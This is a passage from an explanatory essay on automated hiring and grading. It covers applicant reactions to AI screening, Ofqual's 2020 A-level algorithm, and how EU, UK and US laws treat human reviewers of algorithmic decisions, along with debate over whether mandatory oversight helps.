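Full automation reduced applications by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 among men. Chance would not easily explain either drop, but the difference between them is too small to show that women react more strongly. When a person had the final say, the declines were small enough to be due to chance.

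Most of the people who withdrew had chosen not to compete for higher pay in an earlier task. Women who had made that choice received better scores from GPT-4o than any other group, but only 19% of them applied when it alone decided, and an employer would never know it had lost the others.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, a field study by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, found that AI can also attract women. Women applying for technology jobs were less likely than men to complete their applications, but using AI narrowed the gap. Survey answers suggest women expected less bias from an AI than from a person. That expectation may be stronger in a male-dominated industry than in an online experiment, which could explain the different results.

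Some applicants object more to the format of the screen than to who or what scores it. Recorded interviews drove away about half of the applicants in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, even though AI was assigned to evaluate only some of the interviews and people the rest. In a follow-up experiment, participants thought recorded interviews meant more competition and a less fair process. The Ghana experiment could not detect effects like these because it assigned applications to the three arrangements after people had submitted them.

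### England's 2020 exam grades

The largest public rejection of automated grading was of an algorithm that did not use any student's work. In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to base grades on teachers' assessments and to prevent results from rising much above the previous year's. According to Economics Observatory, schools submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and ranked the students within that subject.

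For A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, Ofqual's algorithm then worked out how many of each grade a school should receive. It started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. With complete records, the calculation for the top grade, A*, was

share of A* grades in 2020 = school's past share + (expected share for 2020 students − expected share for past students).

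The expected shares came from national data on how students with similar earlier results later perform. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) describes a school where 12.5% of past entrants in one subject had received an A* and this adjustment reduced the share of top grades. If, for example, the expected shares were 8% for the 2020 students and 10% for the past ones, the school's share would be 12.5 + (8 − 10) = 10.5%, or about two students in a class of 20. Only the two students the teachers ranked highest would get an A*, even if the teachers had proposed an A* for five.

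In large classes, Ofqual used the teachers' ranking of students but not their proposed grades. Small classes provided too little data for this method, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades there, and in the smallest classes it left them unchanged.

A brilliant student could get a lower grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly. Ofqual (2020), in a statement by its chair, Roger Taylor, estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which grades to change, so it relied on appeals.

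The algorithm lowered 39.1% of about 718,000 A-level grades and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. Students received their results on 13 August. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual announced that everyone would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. For almost 98% of entries, that was the teacher's grade.

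Taylor told Parliament that the algorithm had worked as Ofqual intended but had not won public confidence. In a consultation before the results, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of the approach. But students would not accept a lower grade based on a ranking and a statistical prediction when they had not been able to sit the exam. Taylor concluded that a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable. As a regulator, Ofqual had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew similar models.

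Returning to teachers' grades also had drawbacks. The share of A-level entries graded A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. At private schools, the share was 43.3% in 2019, would have been 48.7% under the algorithm, and ended at 60.4%. At sixth-form colleges, the figures were 21.9%, 22.0% and 31.5%. The gap between the two grew from 21 points to 27 under the algorithm, partly because private schools have more small classes, which are rare at sixth-form colleges. Under teachers' grades, it was 29 points.

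We can't know which set of grades was more accurate, because no students sat the exams. Teachers were too generous on average by the standard of earlier years, but they may still have known which of their students deserved higher grades than the algorithm gave.

Taylor's main lesson was that people must be able to affect their result by showing what they can do in a fair test. An engine that marks a student's own essay can meet that condition. A model that judges applicants by how people from the same college performed in the past is more like the 2020 algorithm.

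### When a reviewer takes an employer outside the rules

Some laws apply only when an algorithm decides without a person, while others apply to the tool regardless of who makes the final decision. Most are written so that an employer can't avoid them by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

| Rule | What it covers | Can a nominal reviewer take an employer outside it? |
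|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, including many used in hiring and education | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | No |
| UK data protection law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | No |
| California privacy rules | Tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions | No |
| California civil rights rules | Tools that make employment decisions or help people make them | No |
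| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools whose output dominates the decision | Not by itself, but giving the score less weight can |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Systems that are a substantial factor in a significant decision | No |

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants and evaluating what students have learned. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls on that list. Under Article 6 of the Act, a provider can claim an exemption for some systems, such as those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never for one that profiles people. The guidelines also treat linked components as one system, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a ranking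 tool into parts that each look harmless.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets requirements for *human oversight*, in which a person checks an automated decision and can change it. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer or school to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, tell applicants or students that it uses the system, and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

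Neither article requires a person to confirm every hiring decision or grade. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Under the AI Act alone, an employer could let an algorithm screen applicants while trained staff monitor it and step in when necessary.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14's awareness requirement is hard to enforce and, by focusing on providers, neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. Article 14 is also one-sided because it addresses over-reliance on algorithms but not algorithm aversion, which reduced accuracy more than over-reliance did among Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

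These duties do not yet apply to hiring and education. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. They will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The regulation also weakened a general duty on staff training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

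Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. European data protection authorities say that a token reviewer does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

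In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's score could count as the hiring decision if recruiters almost always follow it.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and one factor in judging this is how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act permits such decisions more widely than the GDPR does, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An employer that makes such a decision must tell the applicant and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. British law thus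 allows full automation with human review on request. In 2020, Ofqual maintained that its grades were not automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Under the new test, that claim would depend largely on whether ranking students counts as meaningful involvement in deciding their grades.

California's privacy rules give the most concrete definition of a reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, an employer without such a reviewer must notify applicants and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The state's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated tools even when a person makes the decision.

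New York City requires a bias audit and a notice to applicants, but no human review. Its law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as several other factors can therefore fall outside the law. Employers must explain in the notice how to request an alternative process but, as Wang and colleagues point out, they do not have to provide one.

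Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that would let people appeal a harmful decision, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, it postponed the start date from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of how to write such a rule, but it may not reflect employers' current duties.

### The case against mandatory oversight

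Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies, many of which let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Because people often oversee algorithms badly, the requirement gives false reassurance and lets an agency adopt a flawed tool it could not otherwise have justified. When the tool causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line reviewer instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

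Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the algorithm's use before it could begin.

One reply to Green is that human oversight is rarely the only safeguard. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight is meant to address risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, and Article 26 requires employers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how well the authorities enforce those other requirements.

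Some reviewers also do the job well. In Grimon and Mills's trial, child protection teams protected children better when they could see a government algorithm's score. This result counters the pessimism about reviewers, but it equally supports Green's demand for evidence, because the county learned that the arrangement worked by testing it.

A defender of human review can also point out that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Job seekers valued an appeal just as much when the system made few mistakes. But a reviewer who approves every recommendation doesn't give applicants a hearing either. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a nominal reviewer gives applicants nothing they can invoke.

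Green's remedy is harder to apply to private employers, which don't need public approval for their hiring tools. The closest equivalent is probably an independent audit, which was the feature job seekers valued least.

### When the more accurate arrangement is restricted

The kind of evidence Green asks for may favour letting the algorithm decide alone. Suppose an employer finds that its algorithm is right in 85 of 100 cases and that recruiters who see its advice are right in 80. If the law restricts solely automated decisions, the employer could assign a recruiter who approves every recommendation. That would keep the algorithm's accuracy, but the decision would probably still count as automated and the applicant would still get no hearing. A recruiter who really decides would satisfy the law but would make five more mistakes per 100 applicants. The employer might even welcome bad overrides,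 because a recruiter who never disagrees with the algorithm looks like a token reviewer.

Human review on request would reduce accuracy much less. If 5% of applicants appeal and the reviewer reverses a fifth of those decisions, she changes 1% of all decisions, so accuracy would fall by only one percentage point even if every reversal were a mistake. In the political science courses where GPT-4 did most of the grading, students asked for a regrade on only 1.4% of answers. British law allows human review only on request for most hiring decisions, and the GDPR allows it where one of its exceptions applies.

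An appeal helps only people who use it, and those with the least time, money or confidence may not. Offering an appeal also raised job seekers' willingness to choose a system by only a little over half as much as having a person decide. If the effects of an appeal and an opt-out add together, offering both would make an automated system about as attractive as one in which a person decides. But everyone who opts out goes to a human evaluator from the start, so the employer would keep the algorithm's advantage only if few people opted out.
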